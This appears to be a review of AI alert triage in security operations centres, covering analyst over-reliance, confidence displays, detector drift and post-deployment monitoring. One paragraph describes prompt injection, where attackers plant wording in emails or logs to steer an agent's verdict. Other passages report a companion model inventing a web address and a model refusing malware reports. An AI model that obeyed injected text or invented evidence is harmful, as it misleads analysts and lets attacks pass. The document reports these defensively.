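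*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts in a university SOC deleted the AI's stated uncertainty from 26 of 108 reports before filing them. The analysts may have resolved the uncertainty themselves, but later readers would not know that the AI had stated any.

When analysts do see a number, it can be hard to interpret. The worked example of automatic closure had 1,500 alerts with a 0.01% risk of being an attack and 382 with a risk of about 0.22%. A tool that displayed its confidence in "harmless" would show 99.99% for the first group and 99.78% for the second. Both look nearly certain, but alerts in the second group are 22 times as likely to be attacks. The break-even risk in that example was 0.04%, so an alert marked 99.78% is worth opening, though an analyst with a full queue is unlikely to read it that way. Showing the risk as "about 1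 in 450" might work better than a percentage, but the analyst would still need to know the break-even risk.

Chowdhury and Tanvir propose an interface that does this arithmetic for the analyst. It shows the calibrated probability, a rough label for how uncertain the case is, and a recommendation that considers how damaging a missed attack would be. This is a sensible way to help analysts understand the output, but it also gives them another recommendation they could accept without checking, and nobody has yet tested it on people.

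### The logic-puzzle experiment

The best evidence on whether people adjust to displayed confidence comes from outside security. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 members of the public to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone and rated their own confidence. They then saw an AI's answer, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The researchers used words because people interpret percentages differently. Earlier studies had treated 75% as high confidence in one case and medium in another.

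The AI was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles, which was better than the roughly 26% that people working alone had solved in a pilot study. On 8 puzzles, which Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated, the AI stated high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On 7 miscalibrated puzzles, it stated low confidence in a right answer or high confidence in a wrong one. On the remaining 5, it stated moderate confidence.

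| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 18 to 23 | 0 to 4 |
| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The automation-bias figure is how often people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one, divided by how often they kept it, so a figure below 1 means they kept it more often. Conservatism bias, a form of under-reliance, is how often people with a wrong answer rejected the AI's right one, divided by how often they accepted it. Misleading confidence made both biases worse. People still rejected wrong advice shown with high confidence more often than they followed it, and they rejected right advice shown with low confidence far more often than they accepted it.

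The 20-point gain is probably the most that displayed confidence could achieve in a task like this. On Fregosi and colleagues' calibrated puzzles, high confidence always meant the advice was right and low confidence always meant it was wrong, so participants could decide whether to take it almost from the label alone. No real detector's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones so completely. A calibrated model that is 80% sure is still wrong one time in five, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those confident errors as miscalibrated.

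The bias figures also have a simpler explanation than calibration. All the wrong advice came with low confidence on calibrated puzzles and high confidence on miscalibrated ones, so the table's automation bias figures of 0.14 and 0.46 are also the figures for low-confidence and high-confidence advice. The experiment shows that people follow confident advice more than hesitant advice, whether or not the confidence is justified.

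This supports premise 4, since people do adjust to what they see. But the labels they adjusted to were unreliable. The label matched the advice on 8 of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, barely better than chance. Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), while calibration made only a small difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that designed its security product around customer ratings could easily end up with one that expresses too much confidence.

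Part of the 18-point gap may come from differences between the puzzles, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the calibrated and miscalibrated labels appeared on different ones. The experiment also can't show whether a mediocre confidence display is better than none, because all the advice came with a statement of confidence.

### From puzzles to alerts

Security analysts probably also treat an AI's confidence as a sign that it is right, since Malamas and Koutras saw something similar in simulated triage. The benefit probably won't be the same size in security work, because the puzzle AI was wrong half the time, which gave participants good reason to think about each answer. In the first worked example, only one "harmless" verdict in 1,882 was wrong. An analyst who checked 50 of those verdicts a day would find an error about every 38 working days, and so would see few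 examples of doubtful verdicts that turned out to be wrong.

A puzzle also contains everything needed to solve it, but the logs behind an alert may not show whether the activity was an attack. Checking more carefully does not help then, unless the analyst can find evidence elsewhere. And professional analysts are much better at their work than the public was at the puzzles, which could make them more willing to overrule a confident AI.

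Bono told the professionals in his phishing trial how accurate the agent was, yet its wrong "harmless" verdicts still led them to miss more attacks. However, they had only the average accuracy for each kind of verdict, and nothing showed them which emails the agent was likely to get wrong. The trial is strong evidence that a general warning is not enough, but it did not test showing the agent's confidence for each email.

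### Explanations and links to evidence

Explanations, a popular remedy for over-reliance, can make it worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of ways to protect people from manipulative AI, cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. It also cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task without it. Explanations should therefore help more with "malicious" verdicts than with "harmless" ones, which are harder to check.

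*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display. One display showed a confidence bar, and another gave two or three sentences of reasons. A third gave counterfactuals, such as a statement that the alert would have had lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. The fourth was a hybrid that showed the confidence bar and let participants open the reasons.

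| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactuals | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Counterfactuals took only 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written reasons, which would add about 9 minutes a day for the 118 alerts the AI flagged in the first worked example. Over a full shift, the difference in workload is more of a concern than the extra time. Ndichu and colleagues report that the most persistent barriers to using explanations include the time needed to compute them during a live investigation, poor integration with existing tools, and formats that do not match the concepts analysts work with.

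The large differences in accuracy are weak evidence about over-reliance, because every participant had both AI and an explanation, and Rajhans does not report how often participants accepted the AI's wrong recommendations. Rajhans observes that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, but gives no figure. The hybrid scored highest for "trust calibration", but this score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a high score could equally mean that participants trusted the AI too much. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and describes the conclusions as preliminary because of the small sample.

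Links to raw evidence are easier to check than a written argument. Banstola and colleagues built an AI "companion" for the university SOC that searches the SOC's logs and outside databases and drafts a report on each alert. At first it described its search results in text. Analysts used it for only three tickets in more than four weeks, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. Analysts kept at least some of these screenshots in 90% of their later reports, and in the last four weeks they used the companion for 47.9% of the SOC's tickets.

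The software captures the screenshots automatically, so analysts spend almost no time on them. The screenshots also save analysts from repeating a search, and they prevent one kind of error, because the language model could invent a search result but not the image. But a screenshot does not show whether the agent should have looked somewhere else.

### Judging first and learning from mistakes

Another remedy is to hide the AI's verdict until the analyst has reached one. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term for designs that interrupt automatic acceptance of AI advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that such designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations when people make one-off decisions. But three of them failed in a study where 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard. Fregosi and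 colleagues' participants also answered every puzzle before seeing the advice, and some still abandoned right answers after seeing confident wrong advice.

A milder design lets people see the verdict but asks them to think of reasons it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance significantly more than ordinary explanations did. The most effective designs tended to be the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. In a SOC, analysts might respond by typing the same reason for every alert.

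Judging first takes longer because the analyst has to do the work that the AI was meant to shorten. If an assistant would have saved 23% of analysts' time, as Copilot did for professionals, judging first adds about 4.5 hours a day for the 118 flagged alerts in the first worked example. Doing the same for the 1,882 alerts the AI closes would take 314 hours, more than most teams could spare. A faster version would let the AI collect the evidence and hide only its conclusion. The analyst would keep much of the time saving, but would still depend on the AI to have searched in the right places.

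Feedback on their own mistakes could teach analysts when to doubt the AI. They seldom get it in normal work, because nobody reopens most closed alerts. A SOC would have to add alerts with known answers and then tell analysts how they did. Five of these a week, at 10 minutes each, would take about 2% of an analyst's time. The effect on reliance is hard to predict. In Malamas and Koutras's simulation, participants tended to change their trust after a serious failure and much less after gradual improvement. Feedback only on the AI's errors might therefore turn over-reliance into under-reliance, so it would also need to include cases where the analyst wrongly overruled the AI.

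### Trust among working analysts

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a qualitative study of 25 people in a wide range of SOC roles, participants said that as they delegated more to language models, their main concern was shifting from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance. This fear is reasonable, but the study records perceptions, so it does not establish how often such misses happen or whether the worried analysts check more carefully.

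Banstola and colleagues give a more detailed and more optimistic account. Two doctoral students spent 14 months working as analysts in the university's SOC while developing the companion. During the last four months, other analysts could choose to use it if managers considered them experienced enough. Six did, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets in the study.

Analysts reused some or all of the companion's text in 91% of their reports, kept its verdict in 67%, and kept its recommended action in 69%. The three analysts said it saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time on a ticket. Two of them had recorded times below their earlier estimates for manual work, but the result for the third was unclear. The reported savings may be unreliable, because the researchers didn't measure times without the companion and the novices in Microsoft's trial greatly overestimated how much time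 AI had saved them.

The analysts could also rewrite the companion's instructions to suit how they investigated and wrote reports. When they did, a typical report matched 98.2% of the companion's draft, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts became more comfortable trusting the companion as they shaped its behaviour.

That may be true, but the similarity of two texts is a poor measure of trust. Analysts who already liked the tool were probably more likely to spend time adapting it. They could also specify the layout they preferred, which left less to edit regardless of the investigation's quality. When the researchers revised only the layout in their own instructions, analysts kept far more of the text, although the companion searched and reasoned as before. The typical match on the 15 tickets that used the revised instructions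 was 94.2%.

### Whether the trust was deserved

Banstola and colleagues did not have anyone independently check the companion's verdicts, so nobody knows how much trust it deserved. They argue that the analysts did not trust it blindly, because the analysts changed verdicts and noticed mistakes. In one case, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the companion had made it up. In another, the companion wrongly linked a computer to malware mentioned only in the alert's background information, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

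These cases show that analysts were reading the drafts, but in both, the companion had made harmless activity look more suspicious than it was. Over-reliance is most dangerous when the companion makes a real threat look harmless, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. The companion called 38 alerts benign, and analysts closed all 38 as benign. They changed its verdict on 36 other tickets, making it less alarming on 34 and more alarming on only 2.

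The analysts may have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless and the analysts knew things the companion did not. For example, 15 of the alerts it called uncertain involved a kind of network tunnel that students at the university often set up for ordinary reasons. But an analyst who accepted every "benign" verdict without reading it would have produced the same record on those 38 alerts. Even if all 38 verdicts were correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 8%, about 200 times the 0.04% threshold for automatic closure in the earlier example.

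Banstola and colleagues suggest that independent analysts could redo some of the tickets. One analyst said a usual ticket took 15 minutes by hand, and at that rate redoing all 108 would take 27 hours.

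## Why a deployed detection model gets worse

Analysts could measure how accurate an AI was on old tickets by redoing them. The AI may be less accurate a year later, because attackers, software and networks change while the model stays the same. Drift is any change after deployment in the data, the attacks or the base rate that makes a model's past performance a poor guide to its current performance.

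### Three kinds of drift

A detection model can get worse when its inputs change. For example, a company might install new backup software that copies thousands of files at night and sets off alerts unlike any in the training data. If the model has learned a rule that also holds for the new software, it stays as accurate and well calibrated as before. Usually, though, it has to extrapolate, and both accuracy and calibration may suffer. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) measured a change of this kind in a major corporation's network traffic. In the group of traffic that had changed most, 18.7% of new samples were outliers, compared with 0.9% of older ones. This is a large change in the inputs, but the figures don't measure how many attacks a detector would miss as a result.

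The base rate can change while attacks and harmless activity look the same as before. Suppose an attack campaign raises the number of attacks in the first worked example from 20 a day to 100, still out of 2,000 alerts:

| | Normal day | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 16% | 50% |
| Attacks among closed alerts | 0.053% | 0.28% |

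This kind of drift makes the scores miscalibrated without changing accuracy. Accuracy is exactly the same here because the AI is right about 95% of attacks and 95% of harmless alerts. But scores that were calibrated on normal days now understate the risk, and a closed alert is five times as likely to be an attack as it was on those days. The base-rate correction would fix the scores, but only if the SOC knew that a campaign had begun.

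The meaning of a pattern can also change. Suppose attackers adopt the remote-support program that a company's own technicians use. Alerts about that program were almost always harmless, but now one in 20 is an attack. The model still gives them the same low score, so its accuracy and calibration both get worse, even though the alerts may look no different.

In practice these changes happen together. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent, partly caused by adversaries, and affecting both attacks and the normal activity around them. One change can also hide another. *NLLog* (2026) trained a detector on the oldest 80% of a public set of security alerts and tested it on the newest 20%. Precision was 98.4%, compared with 99.2% on a random split, even though the false-positive rate was 0.9% rather than 0.14%.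 Precision stayed high because anomalies made up 37.4% of the test data, up from 10.5% of the training data. At the training data's anomaly rate, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 92%.

### Random and time-ordered tests

Researchers usually test a detector on data kept out of its training. If they choose those data at random, the detector trains on some events that happened after the ones in the test, which is impossible in real use. Attacks also come in families of near-copies, and a random split puts members of the same family in both the training and test data, so the test mostly measures how well the detector recognises families it has already seen. In a time-ordered test, the detector trains on earlier data and is tested on later data, so new families are as unfamiliar to it as they would be in a SOC.

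*Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on logs from a supercomputer, divided into windows of 100 lines. A random forest scored an F1 of 0.984 on a random split and 0.400 on a time-ordered split. In one of the random splits, 88% of the test windows had exactly the same counts of each message type as some training window. In the time-ordered test, 1,222 of the 2,746 message types had not appeared before the cutoff. The detector that ranked windows best in time order came third on the random split, so choosing by the random test would have meant choosing the wrong detector.

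These logs record alerts from a supercomputer's own operation rather than attacks, so they cannot show how much performance a security detector would lose. The loss also depends on the detector. *LogCDM* (2026) reports a drop of only 0.095 for its own method on logs from the same machine.

### TESSERACT and Transcend

The best-known demonstration in security is *TESSERACT* by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018). They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, close to estimates of the real share. They tested two prominent malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, first on random splits of all three years, then by training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. They repeated both tests with 90% malware in the training and test data, similar to the mix used for some of the published results.

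| F1 score | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% malware, random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% malware, time order | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 90% malware, random split | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 90% malware, time order | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When the test had a realistic share of malware, training on older apps and testing on newer ones cut DREBIN's score by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. When 90% of the test apps were malware, the results showed almost no drift. A program that labelled every app as malware would score 0.95 on that test, so the result is not evidence that the detectors are robust.

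Pendlebury and colleagues also identified a subtler mistake. Researchers sometimes take their malware from one period and their harmless apps from another, so a classifier can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones. They proposed a set of rules for fair tests and a measure called area under time, which summarises in one number how well a classifier performs over the months after training.

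Transcend, from the same period, is designed to limit the damage once drift has begun. It uses ideas from conformal prediction to measure how well a new app fits the class the model has assigned it, and holds back poor fits for an expert to review. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) gave the method a firmer theoretical basis and tested the result on five years of malware, after removing sources of bias from the original evaluation. The approach is sensible, but drift increases the number of cases it holds back. If a tenth of the alerts the AI closes in the worked example began to look unfamiliar, analysts would have 188 more to review each day, which would more than double their work.

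Retraining is the usual alternative, but an extended *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

### Drift in recent detectors

Newer detectors still get worse after deployment. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained several detectors on the apps from 2013. The table gives results for LightGBM, a widely used model built from decision trees, and for a separate method that experts update by labelling 400 apps every month. Both used features that can be read from an app without running it. Scores are out of 100.

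| Test apps from | LightGBM, F1 | LightGBM, AUC | Updated monthly, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 91.6 | 98.4 | 95.9 |
| 2016–2017 | 40.3 | 82.3 | 87.0 |
| 2018–2025 | 35.7 | 84.0 | 70.5 |

Few organisations would leave a detector unchanged for so long, so the monthly updates are more realistic. They helped a great deal but did not stop the decline.

Detectors can also get worse because harmless apps change. Kamol and colleagues found that these apps had changed more than malware since 2013, probably because programming tools and Android itself had changed. This drift can cause false alarms. *CITADEL* (2025) describes an earlier detector that, despite regular retraining, increasingly called harmless apps malware after 2017. It missed hardly any malware, but only because it flagged so many apps.

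LightGBM's AUC fell much less than its F1, so it still ranked malware above most harmless apps even after its classifications became poor. Part of the loss may come from a threshold that no longer suits the scores. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) found the same pattern when it applied a detector to a different collection of files. The detector still ranked the files well, but the old threshold let about half the malware through. The paper recommends setting a new threshold for each source.

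Network intrusion detectors can perform far worse on later traffic than in random tests. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained a detector on Monday to Thursday of a simulated week and tested it on Friday. It caught 8% of attacks, although its AUC was 0.84. In random tests on the same week, a nearly identical detector had caught 99.8%. During a period on Friday when attacks made up between 46% and 99% of connections, the detector caught at most 0.5% of them. The higher base rate cannot explain this, because a change in base rate alone would not affect recall. Friday's attack types had barely appeared in the training data, so the result reflects both the passage of time and a hard test on new attacks.

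Other network studies found smaller losses. In *SEROA* (2026), three systems that identify services from encrypted traffic scored above 90% on random splits and about 75% in time order. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) found that random splits inflated results by at least 3.5% when the test data came from the weeks just after training. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found almost no loss of recall when it put one week of recorded traffic in time order. A random forest's recall on known attacks fell from 100% to 99.5%, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%.

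That last result is less reassuring than it seems. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot of data cannot show drift, however researchers split it, and a week is close to a snapshot. *DRIFT* (2026) covered a longer period. It tested detectors for the domain names that malware generates to contact its operators, and the performance of those trained on 2023 data declined rapidly within one or two years.

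### Attackers who adapt

Malware would change over time even if nobody tried to evade detection, because its developers update their code as other programmers do. But they also test their malware against defences. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. The malware they release has therefore been selected for being hard to detect.

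Retraining on newly labelled samples does little against attackers who modify malware to evade a detector. Those samples come from malware already in circulation, which may look quite different from what an attacker would build to defeat the retrained model. In a three-year test, *REPLICANT* (2026) used a program that makes such modifications. Retraining raised the detector's average F1 on ordinary malware from 26.7 to 49.8 out of 100, but the program's success rate fell only from 99.9% to 98.2% when it had full access to the detector, and from 93.9% to 88.5% when it did not. Training on evasive samples instead cut the program's success rate to almost nothing but left the average F1 at 29.5. Combining the two methods left the success rate at about 20%.

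Agents built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker may put wording in an email or a log entry to steer the agent's verdict. *CORTEX* mentions this risk along with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Old recordings of attacks are a poor test for prompt injection because the attackers in them had no reason to address an AI agent. An agent could do well on these recordings and then do much worse once attackers knew it was reading their messages. Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring resistance to prompt injection whenever researchers evaluate language models for SOC work.

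### Suppliers who change the model

A SOC that rents a language model can also see drift when its own network has not changed. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), suppliers update a model's weights, safety policies and supporting systems without changing the address customers use to reach it. Customers may then see lower accuracy, more refusals, or output that their software cannot read. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model a supplier documented may not be the one it now serves, which makes any published evaluation less reliable.

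These changes seem fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model services from ten suppliers hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the services. All but three involved models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to be more stable. The method detects small shifts in a model's output probabilities, so some changes may have had no practical effect.

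Replacing a detector's language model can greatly change its performance. Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *MARD*, built an Android malware detector from several agents and tried different language models for the final verdict. On one dataset, 67% of the apps it flagged were malicious with GPT-4o, compared with 89% with Gemini 3 Pro. Recall was 100% and 98% respectively. An update to a single model would probably have a smaller effect, but customers cannot always keep the model they tested. Saul and colleagues lost access to Gemini 3 Pro Preview during an experiment and switched to its successor. The original model had also refused to process about 3 of 500 malware reports because of their content. A stricter content policy could therefore make a detector fail mainly on malicious material.

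### When the AI's mistakes become training data

Retraining requires labels, which in a SOC come largely from analysts' verdicts. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish an alert's true label from the one an analyst assigns, and describe how analysts' feedback influences later filtering. If analysts accept the AI's decisions to close alerts that should have stayed open, those mistakes become training labels and the AI learns to repeat them.

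Suppose the SOC in the worked example retrains its AI every ten days, after 20,000 alerts and 200 attacks. To keep the example simple, analysts judge every flagged alert correctly, but they accept every closure. The first ten attacks the AI closes therefore enter the training data as harmless. The retrained AI gives lower scores to anything that resembles them, including some harmless alerts it used to flag and some attacks it used to catch. Suppose the missed attacks double each time:

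| | Original AI | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 190 | 180 | 160 |
| Attacks closed and labelled harmless | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 990 | 800 | 600 |
| Accuracy, by analysts' labels | 95.05% | 96% | 97% |
| Recall, by analysts' labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Real recall | 95% | 90% | 80% |

The SOC sees fewer false alarms, higher accuracy and perfect recall, even though the model now misses four attacks a day instead of one. Measured recall cannot fall, because every missed attack is labelled "harmless" and so drops out of the recall calculation. With correct labels, the SOC would see that recall had fallen, but accuracy would still rise from 95% to 96.8% because attacks are so rare.

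The rate of doubling is an assumption, and a real model might deteriorate more slowly or stabilise. But there is indirect evidence that the danger is real. Zeng and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself using labels it assigns to new apps. This is similar to an analyst accepting every closure, which gives the AI the same labels it would have assigned itself. DroidEvolver's recall fell from 78% on apps from 2018 to 8% on apps from 2021. A detector that used expert labels also declined, but still had an F1 of 71% in 2021, compared with DroidEvolver's 14%. The two detectors differ in other ways, so self-labelling may not account for the whole gap.

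Careful analysts can't fully prevent this, because correct labels often arrive late. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that the delay is typically significant for malware, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts on a file take about a year to settle. A SOC that retrains every ten days will therefore use some labels that later turn out to be wrong, and it should at least leave out closures that nobody has checked.

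### Whether language models escape drift

Language models may avoid much of this decline, because they can reason about what an activity means instead of matching it to old examples. There is some good evidence for this. Saul and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro read reports of what malware did when it ran in an isolated test environment, and write rules to detect that behaviour. They kept only rules that raised no false alarms on 7,006 harmless files. Their system, Trident, combines these rules with the language model's verdict and a conventional classifier. Using training data from a single month, Trident had an F1 of 0.975 at both the start and the end of the following year, while the conventional classifier fell from 0.975 to 0.91.

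This is partly because behaviour changes more slowly than code. But other models trained on the same behaviour reports did decline, so the language model's general knowledge probably helped it choose patterns that would last. When the model judged reports directly instead of writing patterns, it called 8.8% of harmless files malicious, which Saul and colleagues consider too many for practical use. Trident is therefore better evidence that language models can write durable rules than that an agent's case-by-case reasoning resists drift.

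A language model's training data may also include information about the malware used to test it. The files in Trident's main test date from 2019 and 2020, years before Gemini's training ended. Saul and colleagues therefore wrote new rules from 4,307 malware samples first seen in 2026 and tested them on 589 others from that year. The rules caught 93.9%, almost the same as before, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result. But the rules and the test files came from the same year, so this was not a second test of drift.

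Studies with similar designs are encouraging but have similar gaps. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) reports 98.3% accuracy in a test with 959 malicious software packages published after its model's training data ended. This shows that the system can recognise new threats, but not that its accuracy would last. The agents in *MARD* kept an F1 above 84% on apps from 2017 to 2021, but all those apps are older than the model.

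*AsmRAG* (2026) followed several detectors over about 18 months of new malware. Its own detector, which uses a language model to compare a program's code with known samples, fell from an F1 of 0.968 to 0.951, while a conventional detector fell from 0.948 to 0.905. Reasoning about code seems to have reduced the decline by more than half.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns files. Triaging alerts is a different task, and Tsegai and colleagues call the use of agents for tier 1 triage largely underexplored. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 triaged alerts from one public dataset with 98% accuracy, but a score on recorded data does not show how an agent would perform a year later. Research on finding software vulnerabilities is at a similar stage. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) warns that good results on random splits do not show that a model can find vulnerabilities disclosed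 after its training. *Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2026) claims to be the first systematic test of language models on that task across many successive time periods.

Alert triage also depends on local facts that a language model cannot infer. When attackers adopt a company's remote-support program, an agent can use general knowledge to recognise that such programs are sometimes misused, but not to determine whether a technician had an appointment with the employee at 14:00. An agent that can look up the appointment has an advantage over a classifier because it can use new information without retraining. If the company stops updating the calendar, the agent's verdicts will get worse even if the model and the attacks stay the same.

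## How to monitor a deployed security model

A SOC can easily overlook a decline in its AI's accuracy because analysts see the AI's false alarms but not the attacks it wrongly closes. Analysts complain about false alarms that waste their time, and someone adjusts the system, but a wrongly closed attack can stay hidden until the attacker does visible damage.

When people mainly correct the errors they can see, hand-written detection rules accumulate exclusions, which make a rule ignore a particular program or account. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules whose maintainers often add an exclusion when a rule raises too many false alarms. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and about 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. The study found no sign that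 maintainers removed exclusions sooner when a rule was the only one in the collection that covered an attack technique.

Many of these exclusions may still be justified, since the harmless programs that prompted them may still be running. But attackers can exploit them. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions that refer to a file's path just by choosing the right file name. Showing people the effect of an exclusion before they add it is a partial remedy. At the security company Expel, a bot asks analysts to confirm a change that would suppress a very large number of other alerts (Peters and Hencinski, 2021).

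An AI retrained on analysts' verdicts can develop similar blind spots. Ndichu and colleagues report that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to feed those verdicts back into detection without creating these blind spots.

Other AI systems also fail silently. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that in 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents, no monitoring alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, manual review or complaint. The true share is probably higher, because undiscovered failures never become public incidents. SOCs have no established monitoring method to follow. NIST (2026), which held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI after deployment, reports repeated calls for more guidance.

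### Parallel running and staged release

Before relying on a new model, a SOC can run it in parallel with the old one. The new model receives live alerts and records its verdicts, but the old process still determines the response. Analysts then need to check only the alerts on which the two models disagree. If they disagreed on 60 of the day's 2,000 alerts, checking them would take 10 hours. This can reveal attacks that one model catches and the other misses, but not attacks that both miss. For example, the five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed some of the same attacks. Parallel running also can't show how analysts will behave once they see the new verdicts.

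In a staged release, the SOC lets the new model handle a small share of alerts first and goes back to the old model if something goes wrong. Crashes, missing data and floods of false alarms show up quickly, but missed attacks take longer to notice. In the worked example, 5% of the alerts would include one attack a day. A model with 95% recall would miss one every 20 days and a model with 80% recall one every 5 days, and somebody would still have to find the missed attacks.

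Going back to the old model doesn't undo the new model's decisions. If the new model has wrongly closed alerts for two weeks, the SOC has to run the old model on those alerts or have analysts review them.

The security company Sophos closes more than half of its managed-detection cases without human involvement. Aaron Bugal, one of its security chiefs, told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. Early review helps catch set-up mistakes, but attacks and networks keep changing, so a SOC should continue reviewing decisions after day 180.

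### Statistics on inputs and scores

The easiest check after launch is to compare recent alerts with older ones. Software can track which rules fired, how many records have missing fields, and how the AI's scores are distributed. Nobody has to label any alerts, so the SOC can notice a change within hours.

A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts scores into bins and compares the share of alerts in each bin now, q, with the share in a reference period, p:

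PSI = sum over bins of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Many teams investigate when the PSI exceeds 0.1. With just two bins, flagged and closed, the worked example gives these values:

| | Alerts flagged per day | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 118 | 0 |
| Attack campaign, with 100 attacks a day instead of 20 | 190 | 0.019 |
| Recall falls from 95% to 80% | 115 | 0.00004 |

Even a fivefold rise in attacks leaves the drift index far below the usual limit. The fall in recall is practically invisible, because it removes only three flagged alerts a day, and the count typically varies by about ten through chance alone. More bins would help somewhat, but attacks are too rare to affect the totals much. New backup software, however, could push the index over the limit without causing the AI to miss anything. A high drift index is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a low one doesn't show that the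 AI is still catching attacks.

Statistics about how an agent investigates may be more useful. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested tended to close alerts when their searches came back empty. If the share of empty searches suddenly rises, perhaps because a server has stopped sending its logs, the SOC should reopen the alerts the agent recently closed. Ordinary uptime monitoring would not reveal this problem. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that run language models, describes silent failures in which a service returns a normal success code and passes every health check but fails at its task.

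### Auditing closed alerts

To estimate how many attacks the AI is closing, people have to review a random sample of the closed alerts. Suppose auditors review 100 of the 1,882 alerts the AI closes each day, which takes about 17 hours of work. One of the 1,882 is an attack, so the auditors find a missed attack about every 19 days, assuming for now that they recognise every attack they see.

Over 30 days they find 1.6 attacks on average. If the AI's recall falls from 95% to 80%, it closes four attacks a day instead of one, and the auditors find about 6.4 in 30 days. The actual number varies by chance. If m is the average, then approximately

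probability of n finds = e^(−m) × m^n / n!

The SOC has to decide how many finds in 30 days should raise an alarm:

| Finds that raise an alarm | False alarm when recall is still 95% | Alarm when recall has fallen to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 22% | 95% |
| 4 or more | 8% | 88% |
| 5 or more | 2% | 76% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 61% |

Setting the alarm at five finds is a reasonable compromise. It catches the fall about 75% of the time within one month and 94% of the time within two. But this is slow, because in 30 days the AI would close 120 attacks, 90 more than before. Reviewing 200 alerts a day would provide the same evidence in 15 days, but would double the daily work.

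An audit that finds no missed attacks is only mildly reassuring. Even with recall at 95%, auditors would find none in about one month out of five. If 3,000 reviews turn up no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the share of attacks among closed alerts is about 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. At that limit, the model could still be missing about 1.9 attacks a day, nearly twice the true number in this example.

These figures are also based on one alert per attack. If one attack sets off 40 similar alerts and the AI closes them all, the auditors will tend to find several in one month and none in the next, so their monthly counts will vary more by chance.

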